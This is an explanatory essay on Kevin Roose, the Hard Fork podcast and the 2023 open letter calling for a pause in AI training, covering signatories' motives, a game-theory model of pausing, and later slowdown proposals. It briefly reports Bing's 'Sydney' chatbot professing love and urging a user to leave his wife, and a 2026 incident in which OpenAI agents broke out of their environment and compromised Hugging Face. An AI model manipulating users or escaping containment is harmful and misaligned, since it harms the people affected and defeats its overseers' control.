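# Kevin Roose and Hard Fork on the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

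## The pause letter, and what Roose thought about AI before it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter in which the institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer new technologies away from large-scale harm. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. At the time, Kevin Roose wrote a technology column for the New York Times and hosted Hard Fork, a weekly Times podcast that had turned largely to AI, with Casey Newton. About five weeks before the letter, Roose had published a conversation with a Microsoft chatbot that became world news. But his opinion of the pause is hard to determine, because much of what he said about AI in those months was said while interviewing someone or talking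 with a friend.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked "all AI labs" to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the computing process that produces an AI model. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and research that didn't need a larger model could continue. The request affected only a few labs. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, says that only a very small pool of actors had the capability to train such systems.

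The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4." When asked about this, the staff replied that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but they did not specify one. An outsider would have had trouble working one out because OpenAI had left the details of GPT-4 out of its technical report, as Akhil (2023) noted in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

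The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, a temporary ban. In the meantime the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them, and the protocols were to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is not obvious how anyone in 2023 could have met it for a large language model. Researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, more reliable and easier to interpret. Developers would also help policymakers to set up:

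- regulators dedicated to AI, and a system of auditing and certification
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

No government was going to do all this by September 2023, and the Future of Life Institute conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its staff hoped, more modestly, that competing companies would use the six months to stop and agree on how to proceed more safely, and that the call would build political will for the rest.

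The letter gave both near-term and long-term reasons for a pause. The institute asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, whether they should automate away fulfilling jobs or build minds that might replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. (The statement that the Center for AI Safety issued that May dealt only with extinction.) The underlying complaint was that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The institute also quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that the point had come. It cited the restraint societies had shown over human cloning as a precedent, and later cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments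 with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it. Other signatories included Elon Musk, whose motives people soon disputed; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; historian Yuval Noah Harari; physicist John Hopfield; and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind but no chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the labs whose training a pause would mainly have stopped.

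The public learned of the letter about a week after the date printed on it. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported Musk's signature in TIME on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives the same day for Bengio's. Somebody had shared the text on social media before the institute meant to release it, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, which makes the growth in signatures hard to trace. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later Akhil put the number above 30,000, yet the institute's copy of 5 May shows 27,565. The institute tightened its checks after the false signatures, which may explain the fall, though it did not say so. These counts support only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of signatures within weeks.

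### Roose, Newton and Hard Fork

Roose had been a Times columnist since 2017 (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*) and had written a book on AI and automation before ChatGPT existed. Newton was for many years the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, and in October 2020 founded Platformer, a newsletter on technology and democracy. Newton's opinions are his own and are not evidence of what Roose believes.

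Roose and Newton pitched the show in 2021, when they expected cryptocurrency to be the big story ("hard fork" is a cryptocurrency term). By the time it launched in October 2022, the cryptocurrency boom was over, and ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that they soon had executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on regularly, and from the beginning asked them how they planned to build their systems safely. He discloses in the piece that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The show ran until September 2026, when the hosts left to start another AI podcast, Machine Gods, with NPR.

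In *Leaving The Times*, Roose describes Hard Fork as a conversation between two reporters who are friends and who don't take themselves or each other too seriously, even when the story is serious. That tone matters when reading a transcript for the hosts' convictions.

### December 2022: the case for general models

On 16 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Roose discussed it at length with the political journalist Brian Beutler. In the transcript, Crooked Media's *Reading the GPT Leaves* (2022), Beutler is the more worried of the two. Roose told him that AI researchers argued about the risks constantly. One camp, which he said included serious philosophers and researchers, feared a rogue system capable enough to turn on people and end civilisation. Another thought this fear totally overblown. Many people were in between, worried about some of the dangers and keen on safeguards.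 Roose did not put himself in any of these camps. He said that a hundred researchers would give a hundred different answers.

He was more forthcoming about what kind of AI to build. Beutler asked why society should open a Pandora's box for conveniences like transcription when a more limited program might do. The distinction is between narrow AI, which does one thing or a few things well, and artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would handle nearly any intellectual task. Roose began with the reply he had heard from researchers, that many tasks that look narrow turn out to need a broad model of human language. A therapy chatbot, for example, has to follow whatever a patient brings up.

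Beutler then asked Roose who he thought, as a reporter, had the stronger argument, and this time Roose gave his own view. He pointed to the customer-service bots on airline websites, which soon run out of answers and pass the customer to a human. He said larger and more general language models did better, which he called an empirical finding. He also argued that work on such models had unexpected benefits, citing DeepMind's use of the same type of AI to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had failed to solve for decades.

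This is a claim about usefulness, and Roose kept it separate from the question of safety. He said that whether the risks of general AI outweighed its added benefits was a matter of "subjective judgment calls", and he made no such call himself. The pause proposed in the letter would have stopped work on larger general models but not on narrow ones. If Roose was right, it would have delayed useful tools, since a better therapy bot and a better research tool might well come out of the next big training run. His argument leaves open whether a pause would have been worth that delay.

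Elsewhere in the interview, Roose sounded less optimistic than Beutler took him to be. He said that technology made people better off in the long run, but that people did not live in the long run; some workers in the Industrial Revolution waited about fifty years for higher real wages. He thought early critics of social media had wrongly assumed it would never catch on, and that some people were making the same mistake with AI. He was "a little bit pessimistic" about government because legislators were still trying to understand social media after twenty years. That remark was about how well they understood the technology, so it is only indirect evidence of what he would have thought of a moratorium.

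At the end of the interview, Beutler asked Roose whether he worried about the robot apocalypse. "Sure," Roose said with a laugh, adding that he thought you had to. It didn't keep him up at night, but he said everyone needed to pay attention to it. He thought a legitimate goal was to find good uses for the technology and put real pressure on the companies to make it harder to misuse. This was the closest he came to proposing a policy in the interview, and it assumes that the companies will keep building AI.

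### Sydney

Two months later he did lose sleep, over a conversation with the chatbot Microsoft had put into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft gave reporters early access, and Roose liked the search functions so much that he announced he was making Bing his default. On the evening of 14 February 2023 he spent about two hours with the chat function, trying to find out what it would refuse to do. He had read that users could draw out a persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, and he asked it about its "shadow self", a term from Jungian psychology for the hidden side of a personality. The chatbot produced text about wanting to be alive and hacking into computer systems, followed by a declaration of love for Roose and advice that he leave his wife. He tried to change the subject, but the declarations continued. The Times printed the whole transcript, some 10,000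 words.

Roose told Rufus Griscom, in an interview for the Next Big Idea Club, that the program was not sentient and that he had known this even while he was unnerved. He also granted that a person who asks a chatbot about its shadow self can hardly complain when the answers are creepy. He found it less comforting that even Microsoft could not tell him why it had happened. He called the episode one of the biggest changes of opinion of his career.

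Roose was still telling the story at least two years later, in an episode of The Last Invention, a podcast produced by Longview Investigations. He said Microsoft's inability to explain a product it was about to release to millions "freaked me out more than the conversation itself". People had known how steam engines worked when they built railways around them, he said, but nobody understood these models that well. Hindsight may have influenced his comparison of the two shocks, but the worry already appears in the 2023 interview.

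It is also very close to the institute's complaint about systems that their own creators cannot understand or predict. Roose thus shared much of the letter's diagnosis before it appeared. But the letter called for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, and Sydney, the chatbot that alarmed him, ran on an early version of GPT-4, as he later explained. The pause would have left that model in service. Roose also told Griscom that AI could disrupt society in all kinds of ways even if it never improved again; he had in mind a chatbot egging on a lonely or violent person.

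Griscom also raised a more drastic proposal than a pause, that humanity should agree not to pursue AGI at all. "I think the die is cast on this unfortunately," Roose replied. He disliked sounding like a fatalist, but he said the push towards AGI was already under way, and he doubted that AGI would arrive as a single moment. He expected people to lose their advantage in one field after another, as they already had in chess. The interview came out on 2 March 2023, according to Podknife's *Is AI Moving Too Fast?* (2023), nearly three weeks before the date on the letter. His answer doesn't establish what he would have thought of a six-month pause, because giving up AGI for good is a far larger demand, and someone could think it hopeless but still think a pause worth trying. The word "unfortunately" also suggests that he regretted the prospect and was not opposed to restraint itself.

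### How far each kind of evidence goes

Roose's reporting shows which events and sources he took seriously. When he reports that researchers fear a catastrophe, he may or may not share that fear. In his columns, he can argue in the first person. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes a later column in which he wrote that he had "come to believe" AI was bigger than most people understood. A similar statement about the pause would show what he thought of it.

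Roose's questions to guests are poor evidence of what he believed. An interviewer who asks an AI lab's chief executive why the company won't stop may want it to stop, or may want to hear how the executive defends continuing. The questions do show that he thought the issue deserved an answer.

Roose comes closer to giving his opinion in conversation with Newton, but he has explained why those remarks should be treated with caution. In 2023 he told the Longform podcast that print pieces feel permanent and definitive, whereas podcast hosts can return to a subject and change their minds. They can say they don't know what to make of something and add, "ask me again in a month." The pause letter appeared suddenly, and well-informed people disagreed about it, so a remark from the week of its release is good evidence of Roose's first reaction but much weaker evidence of a settled position.

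The remaining sources are interviews Roose gave elsewhere. They are the most direct evidence of his views outside the Times, although other people chose the questions and the Next Big Idea Club condensed his answers. His conversations with Beutler and Griscom took place before the letter. In the Last Invention episode, he talks about Sydney and the opacity of the models but gives no opinion on the pause. He may have given one in his column or on Hard Fork.

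What Roose said in 2022 and 2023 doesn't establish what he thinks now either. He asked listeners to check back in a month, and he has since had more than three years to reconsider. In that time he has written *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a history of the race to build AGI based on more than 150 interviews with insiders at the three leading labs. He also still discusses the subject in public, as in WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, from November 2026.

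## Why people signed, and how far to trust them

In the pause letter's first week, people argued as much about those behind it as about the pause. Some believed the signatories were experts who were sincerely alarmed. Others suspected a plan to slow down a competitor, and they suspected Elon Musk most. The linguist Emily Bender complained that warnings of doom advertise the companies that build AI. All of these views may be partly true, because tens of thousands of people signed, for different reasons. The best evidence about the less famous signatories comes from two MIT students.

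### What early signatories told interviewers

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, plus nearly every early signatory at MIT. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke in person with 21 signatories. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

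Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong remedy. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted regulators to notice, since he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", because an executive who already wanted to slow down could now point to it.

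Only a few signatories shared the fear of extinction. One was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI. Most talked about propaganda, scams using cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a handful of companies. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained about engineering standards. He said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't just build one and let the public try it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also signed. According to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023), he did not expect self-improving machines to escape human control any time soon, and worried more about "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists.

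This is the strongest evidence that the alarm was sincere. An emeritus professor had little to gain commercially from a pause, and many of these people were criticising their own field. Their worries also differed too much to look rehearsed.

The study has serious limits, though, and Struckman and Kupiec admit most of them. They wrote it for an MIT course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they call the sampling bias "unabashed". About a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, probably those most eager to explain themselves. The institute had approached hundreds of experts before publishing the letter, so the early signatories may differ a good deal from the strangers who signed online afterwards. Nearly all the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, when no pause had begun, so anyone who had hoped for one in March had some reason to deny it. People also rarely volunteer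 a discreditable motive. The study shows that some academics signed for honest and very different reasons, but it shows almost nothing about Musk.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, gave a similar account of the letter's purpose. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being taken for Luddites. His main goal, he said, was to make the conversation legitimate. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said. By that standard the letter had succeeded, and he pointed to the Senate hearings that followed.

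This was a convenient thing to say six months later, when there had been no pause, but some evidence from the time supports it. Within days of the letter's release, Institute staff had written that they hoped to build political will, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Hard Fork that week that the letter's backers probably meant it as a "conversation starter". Tegmark had not dropped the demand either. The Decoder quotes him as saying that models more powerful than the existing ones had to wait until they could meet agreed safety standards. He apparently wanted the pause but did not expect to get it.

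### Musk and the other competitors

Musk had reasons to want OpenAI slowed down. He co-founded the company and left on poor terms in 2018, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* recounts. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2023). The Musk Foundation also gave the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, about 3.5 million euros in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

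The pause would also have suited OpenAI's competitors. A limit set at GPT-4 would have held OpenAI where it was, while a company further behind could have kept training until it caught up. Musk had an AI business to consider when he signed, and so did Mostaque, who ran Stability AI.

Musk made the suspicion worse by later starting his own AI company. According to a newsletter republished by AIPressRoom, he set up X.AI in 2023 to build AI that would "understand the true nature of the universe". This looks like hypocrisy, because he had just asked the industry to stop training its largest models. A new company was also unlikely to pass GPT-4 within six months, so the pause would hardly have held Musk back.

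But his complaint about OpenAI, which he said he had created as a counterweight to Google, allows another explanation. A person who thinks AI is dangerous and trusts nobody else to build it might well call for a halt and start a competitor in the same year. The fear could be real even though acting this way would be self-serving.

In June 2023 Musk told an audience in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted his opinion on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He also said that a good outcome was most likely but that a catastrophe was possible. If he really expected no pause, he did not sign in order to freeze OpenAI for six months. But his own word is the only evidence of what he expected, and he might have valued bad publicity for OpenAI even without a pause.

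Rivalry does not explain much about the rest of the list, since most of the people in the MIT study were not trying to overtake anyone. People at leading AI companies can also want to slow AI development, as a later appeal shows. In July 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff at those companies were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, put the number of signatures at 1,224 and added that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the appeal. An established lab might welcome rules that keep newcomers out, so the companies' endorsements are weaker evidence than their employees' signatures. The employees are mostly different people from the 2023 signatories and were writing three years later, so their appeal makes it more plausible that the 2023 signatories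 were sincere but does not prove it of any particular one.

### Bender's charge

Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, explained her objection in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023). When people read fluent text, she said, they imagine a mind behind it, even if a program has only strung together likely words. If they hear that the program might end the world, they conclude that its maker has built something extraordinarily powerful. She called such talk "a large distraction and a sales technique". In her view, it distracts from harm already happening, such as chatbots producing falsehoods and repeating racist remarks.

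She was harsher about the letter itself. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, quotes her as accusing it of "unhinged A.I. hype, helping those building this stuff sell it", although she agreed with some of what it asked for. She also distrusted the institute because of its association with longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to humanity's survival in the very distant future.

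The charge is stronger than it first looks because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. A sincere signatory who describes chatbots as the forerunners of uncontrollable minds still gives their makers free advertising. Something similar happened in the Senate that spring, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would do the world significant harm, and asked them to regulate it. His biographer Keach Hagey told Longview Investigations that the lawmakers "loved him". One senator asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman's warning improved his standing in Washington but put little burden on his company, as none of the broad protections he recommended became law.

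But Altman had not signed the pause letter, and the charge is a weak explanation of why other people did. Winfield and Vardi had no chatbot to sell. Many of the people in the MIT study signed because they were worried about the same present-day harms as Bender. Asking companies to stop work on their next product would also be a strange way to market it, even if the existing ones stayed on sale.

The charge also assumes that the systems are much less powerful than the warnings suggest, which has become harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its most advanced development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That pause meant giving up some progress for the sake of caution. But the suspicion has lasted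 beyond 2023. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called AI executives' warnings of catastrophe misleading.

### Newton's answer to the critics

Newton addressed several of these objections in his newsletter, Platformer, the day before Hard Fork released its interview with Pichai. In the column, *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, he begins by saying that he would not have been concerned by AI's progress in November 2022. He changed his mind after ChatGPT and its competitors came out and he saw some worrying signs. A fake photograph of the Pope in a white puffer coat had fooled him. One of Meta's language models had leaked, and somebody had got it running on a laptop. Tech companies were also cutting their AI ethics teams.

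He then goes through the criticisms, including Bender's charge and her view that the letter was a "hot mess". He calls the wrongly listed names an embarrassment for a group worried about AI-powered deception; they had included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. He mentions Musk's funding of the institute and Musk's own ambitions in AI. He also cites the Times columnist Ezra Klein, who thought business models mattered more than speed, because a chatbot funded by advertisers might manipulate people even if it arrived slowly.

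Newton calls these "good and necessary criticisms" and says he applies "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk says, but the signatories' argument persuades him. AI seems to him to be changing faster than society can absorb, and a brief pause seems a small request next to AI's possible effects on jobs, cybersecurity and geopolitics. Governments would need time to settle basic questions, such as whether a model as big as GPT-4 should run on a laptop and which agency should regulate it. During the pause, people could also observe GPT-4's effects on the world. Newton had covered the backlash against social media, where lies spread faster than anyone could moderate them, and concluded that slowing things down often helped.

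Newton admits that he doesn't know whether the worst predictions will come true. His case for the pause doesn't depend on extinction, or even on a machine much cleverer than GPT-4, so much of Bender's criticism doesn't apply to it. Its weakness is that the benefits he describes come mostly from delaying the *release* of larger models, whereas the letter asked labs to stop *training* them. A lab could train a new model, keep it private for six months, and give the public all the breathing space he wanted. To justify a halt in training, he would have needed to say more about what could go wrong inside a lab before release.

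Newton's reasoning about Musk is sound. The letter's complaint was that companies were racing to build systems they could not explain, and even if Musk signed only to hurt OpenAI, that would not make the complaint false. Microsoft, for example, could not tell Roose why its chatbot had declared its love for him.

Motives matter more when readers have to take a signatory's word for something, such as how likely a disaster is. Newton is right to discount the word of signatories with a stake in the outcome. Motives are also a reason to examine a proposal's details, including the choice of GPT-4 as the limit. The MIT interviews suggest a further discount that Newton did not apply. Vardi signed the letter although he disagreed with nearly all of it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many experts feared losing control of civilisation. It is better evidence that many of them thought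 the industry was going too fast.

### What Roose has said about motives

There is no known statement by Roose, outside the Times, about why people signed the letter or whether Musk had an ulterior motive.

Before the letter existed, Roose told Beutler that serious philosophers and researchers feared a rogue AI. He was describing a camp within AI research rather than the letter's signers, but he evidently did not think the fear was only a marketing device.

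Roose's 2026 book is about the people who run the labs. As NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) summarises it, the billionaires behind the technology have been fighting over the possibility of rogue AI for a decade or more. If so, the quarrel began years before ChatGPT was released, which makes it harder to believe that anyone invented the danger in 2023 to sell chatbots, though a business can still benefit from an old fear. The excerpt Roose published in The Atlantic is about the feud between Altman and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Neither man was among the letter's prominent signatories.

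## Whether the labs could have paused

Hard Fork released an interview with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 31 March 2023, two days after news of the letter broke. Mollman (2023) reported on it for Fortune the same day in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*. Pichai said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today". When one of the hosts asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments, and he said the idea needed a lot more thought.

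Pichai objected that sending the email would achieve little if other companies carried on, but he did not claim that he was unable to send it.

That is a fair objection to a pause by Google alone, but the letter had asked for one that included all the key companies. Mollman doesn't report whether Pichai would send his email on the same day that OpenAI's chief executive sent the same one, which would have been more revealing. Pichai's reasoning also pointed towards the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, but he did not endorse one. He said AI was too important not to regulate and "too important an area not to regulate well", which commits him to very little. Yet when the hosts asked about AI destroying humanity, he conceded that it was within the range of possibilities.

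The exchange does not show what either host thought. A host might ask the email question to press Pichai because he wanted a pause, or to let Pichai explain why the letter was naive. Mollman also does not say which host asked it. Newton had called the pause a small request in his column the day before, so the question would have fit his view, but that does not show what Roose thought.

In a June article, Mollman credited Pichai with calling the situation "sort of a collective action problem". Mollman's March report does not contain the phrase, so it is uncertain whose words they were. The term does fit Pichai's argument, because it describes a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses.

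### An illustration with two labs

Suppose only two labs can train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and each must decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both its business and the danger it shares with everyone else.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
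| **Lab A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If Lab B continues, Lab A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Lab A therefore does better by continuing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

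Suppose a government fines any lab that continues, and the fine costs the lab 2. If the other lab pauses, continuing is now worth 2 and pausing is worth 3. If the other lab continues, continuing is worth −1 and pausing is worth 0. Each lab therefore does better by pausing, whatever the other does. With these numbers, any fine above 1 has this effect.

The government also has to catch labs that cheat. If it catches only some of them, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to be more than 1. A fine of 2 works only if the government catches more than half of the cheaters. If it catches a quarter of them, the fine has to be more than 4, and if cheating is almost impossible to detect, the fine has to be enormous.

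Both labs would be better off with the fine, since each would get 3 instead of 1. A lab can therefore race ahead and ask for regulation without contradicting itself. But a lab that only wants to look responsible can do the same, so Pichai's call for government involvement is weak evidence of what he wanted.

The answer also depends on the numbers. If a lab believed that larger models were dangerous even for whoever built them first, continuing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to do whatever its rival did. A fine would be unnecessary, but each lab would need good reason to expect the other to pause. The blogger thezvi seems to have had something like this in mind in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, arguing that would-be partners often fail to cooperate chiefly because neither trusts the other to go along. Pichai's reply fits either version, because in both a lab loses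 by pausing alone.

Other critics would have rejected the table. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposed the letter, did not see much risk from AGI. If he was right, two labs that paused would have given up useful progress for very little benefit, and there was no problem for a government to solve.

### Competition from China

In the illustration, a government can fine both labs, but an American government cannot fine a Chinese lab. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, but he too thought a pause made no sense. "The research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here," he told NPR, as Mollman reports. Hinton took the danger seriously, so this objection can't be dismissed as an excuse for carrying on.

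This reply gets weaker the longer a pause lasts, and the letter asked for *at least* six months. thezvi estimated that at most four places in the world could train a model beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. A large training run is slow and expensive, and it takes specialised equipment, expertise and good data. If the estimate was right, a Chinese lab outside those four could have used the six months to catch up but not to overtake, though he does not name the four.

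A slowdown lasting years would have to include China. The AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen accepted this in a plan they published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes them as recommending a deal between all the major powers, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such a deal would meet Hinton's objection in principle, but a treaty among rival powers is far harder to get than an agreement among four companies.

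### Checking that everyone had stopped

The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not specify who would inspect the labs or what they would look for. It did at least target training, the stage of development that is easiest to control, because training a larger model still required a great deal of scarce equipment. thezvi argued that a small group could manage almost every other step without much trouble. There was little hope of controlling what people built on GPT-4, which already existed, and almost none of controlling what they did with Llama, the Meta model that had leaked.

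The letter allowed labs to go on improving their existing models, and thezvi expected OpenAI to switch its spare computing power to GPT-4. A data centre running at full capacity would then not have shown that a lab was breaking the pause. An inspector would have needed access to the lab's records or machines to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, and in March 2023 no agreement gave anyone that access.

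Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times that the pause was "not plausibly implementable", according to Mollman. Gomez had a business to protect, but OpenAI had a bigger one, and it had also written, in the statement that the letter quoted, that it might become important for the most advanced labs "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning the computing power used to create new models. OpenAI presumably thought such an agreement was possible.

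Although thezvi was glad of the letter, he conceded that a government ban would require "extreme dystopian nightmares" to enforce and would protect the companies already in front. He answered that the first six months would be voluntary, so these problems would not arise yet. But a voluntary pause has no fines, and without fines both labs in the table continue.

His better answer is that little was at stake. He did not think a six-month pause would erase whatever lead OpenAI had, and if he was right, the labs also had little to gain by cheating. In the table, continuing alone might be worth 3.2 instead of 4, and pausing alone 0.8 instead of 0. Any penalty above 0.2 would then make pausing the better choice for both labs, and the embarrassment of publicly breaking a promise might be enough. This is the most plausible way a voluntary pause could have worked. It assumes that the labs saw the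 stakes as thezvi did, and Pichai's reply suggests that Google did not.

### What six months could have achieved

By thezvi's own account, a pause would have had little direct effect. OpenAI might not even have begun training GPT-5, and companies could have kept collecting data and improving their techniques, then trained a better model six months later. He valued the pause almost entirely as a precedent, because labs that had agreed to stop when little was at stake would find it easier to stop again when the stakes were higher.

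The labs could also have used a pause to improve safety testing. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested whether the model might threaten humanity's existence. thezvi pointed out that the final GPT-4 was substantially more capable than the version ARC had tested, and that OpenAI gave it plug-ins, which connect it to other software, less than two weeks after releasing it. He thought a much better test would cost only a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model. Six months sounds like a realistic amount of time to design one and get every lab to agree to use it, but not to make models "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

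Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent AI for many years, thought six months was far too short and refused to sign. The economist Tyler Cowen warned that the pause might last longer than planned, since temporary government programmes often become permanent. thezvi replied that the pause was not a government programme, which was true of the voluntary version but not of a government moratorium. Others worried about a hardware overhang, in which chips would keep improving and accumulating during a pause and the first training run afterwards might produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. thezvi took this seriously for a pause of several years but not for one of six months.

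The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the letter proposed six months and not six weeks or six years. thezvi thought six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and six years was too long for anyone to accept. Aaronson also asked the harder question of when anyone would know that it was safe to resume. thezvi would have resumed once robust checks showed an acceptably small risk to humanity's existence. The letter set a much stricter condition, requiring confidence that a powerful system's effects would be positive. thezvi supported the letter but thought this condition came close to a ban. A lab that joined might therefore have been agreeing to a pause much longer than six months.

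### How feasible a slowdown looks now

By 2026 some of the strongest calls for a slowdown came from inside the labs. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced development without waiting for its competitors, a step Pichai had thought pointless. Unlike Google in 2023, OpenAI was responding to harm its own systems had just caused. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, then wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". In the same passage, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he also urged governments to make international coordination a top priority.

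The March 2023 letter asked for a verifiable pause within weeks, as if the tools for checking one existed, but they were still missing in mid-2026. That June, Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* called "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse". In July, AI workers appealed to Washington for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the workers' appeal but argues that a pause button is inadequate, and that the public should stop the industry's attempt to replace human labour altogether.

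On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. The proposal clearly improves on the 2023 letter because it ties the end of each halt to evidence of safety rather than a date. It also needs a measure of ability that all the labs trust. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But the proposal is only an offer, and competitors would still need a way to check each other's figures.

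Competition law may be another obstacle. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. In 2023, thezvi had heard someone at a gathering insist that it would be illegal for companies to agree to the pause, and had dismissed the claim as false. The lawsuit does not prove him wrong, because it is only an allegation. But competition law does restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and a joint promise to stop training would look more like one than a few public remarks do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A moratorium imposed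 by law would avoid much of this difficulty, which is a better argument for involving governments than the one Pichai gave.

### What Roose has said about slowing down

Roose has made no known statement outside the Times about whether the labs could have carried out the 2023 pause. He came closest a few weeks before the letter, when he told Griscom that "the die is cast" on AGI, but he was talking about giving up AGI for good.

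His clearest later statement is in *Introducing Machine Gods*, which he wrote with Newton when they launched their new podcast. Newton and Roose (2026) declare that "nothing is inevitable" and that the choices people make over the next few years will determine which future they get. They were denying that either dystopia or utopia was bound to follow, whereas Roose's fatalism in 2023 was about whether people would go on trying to build AGI. A person could believe both that AGI is coming and that its consequences are still open.

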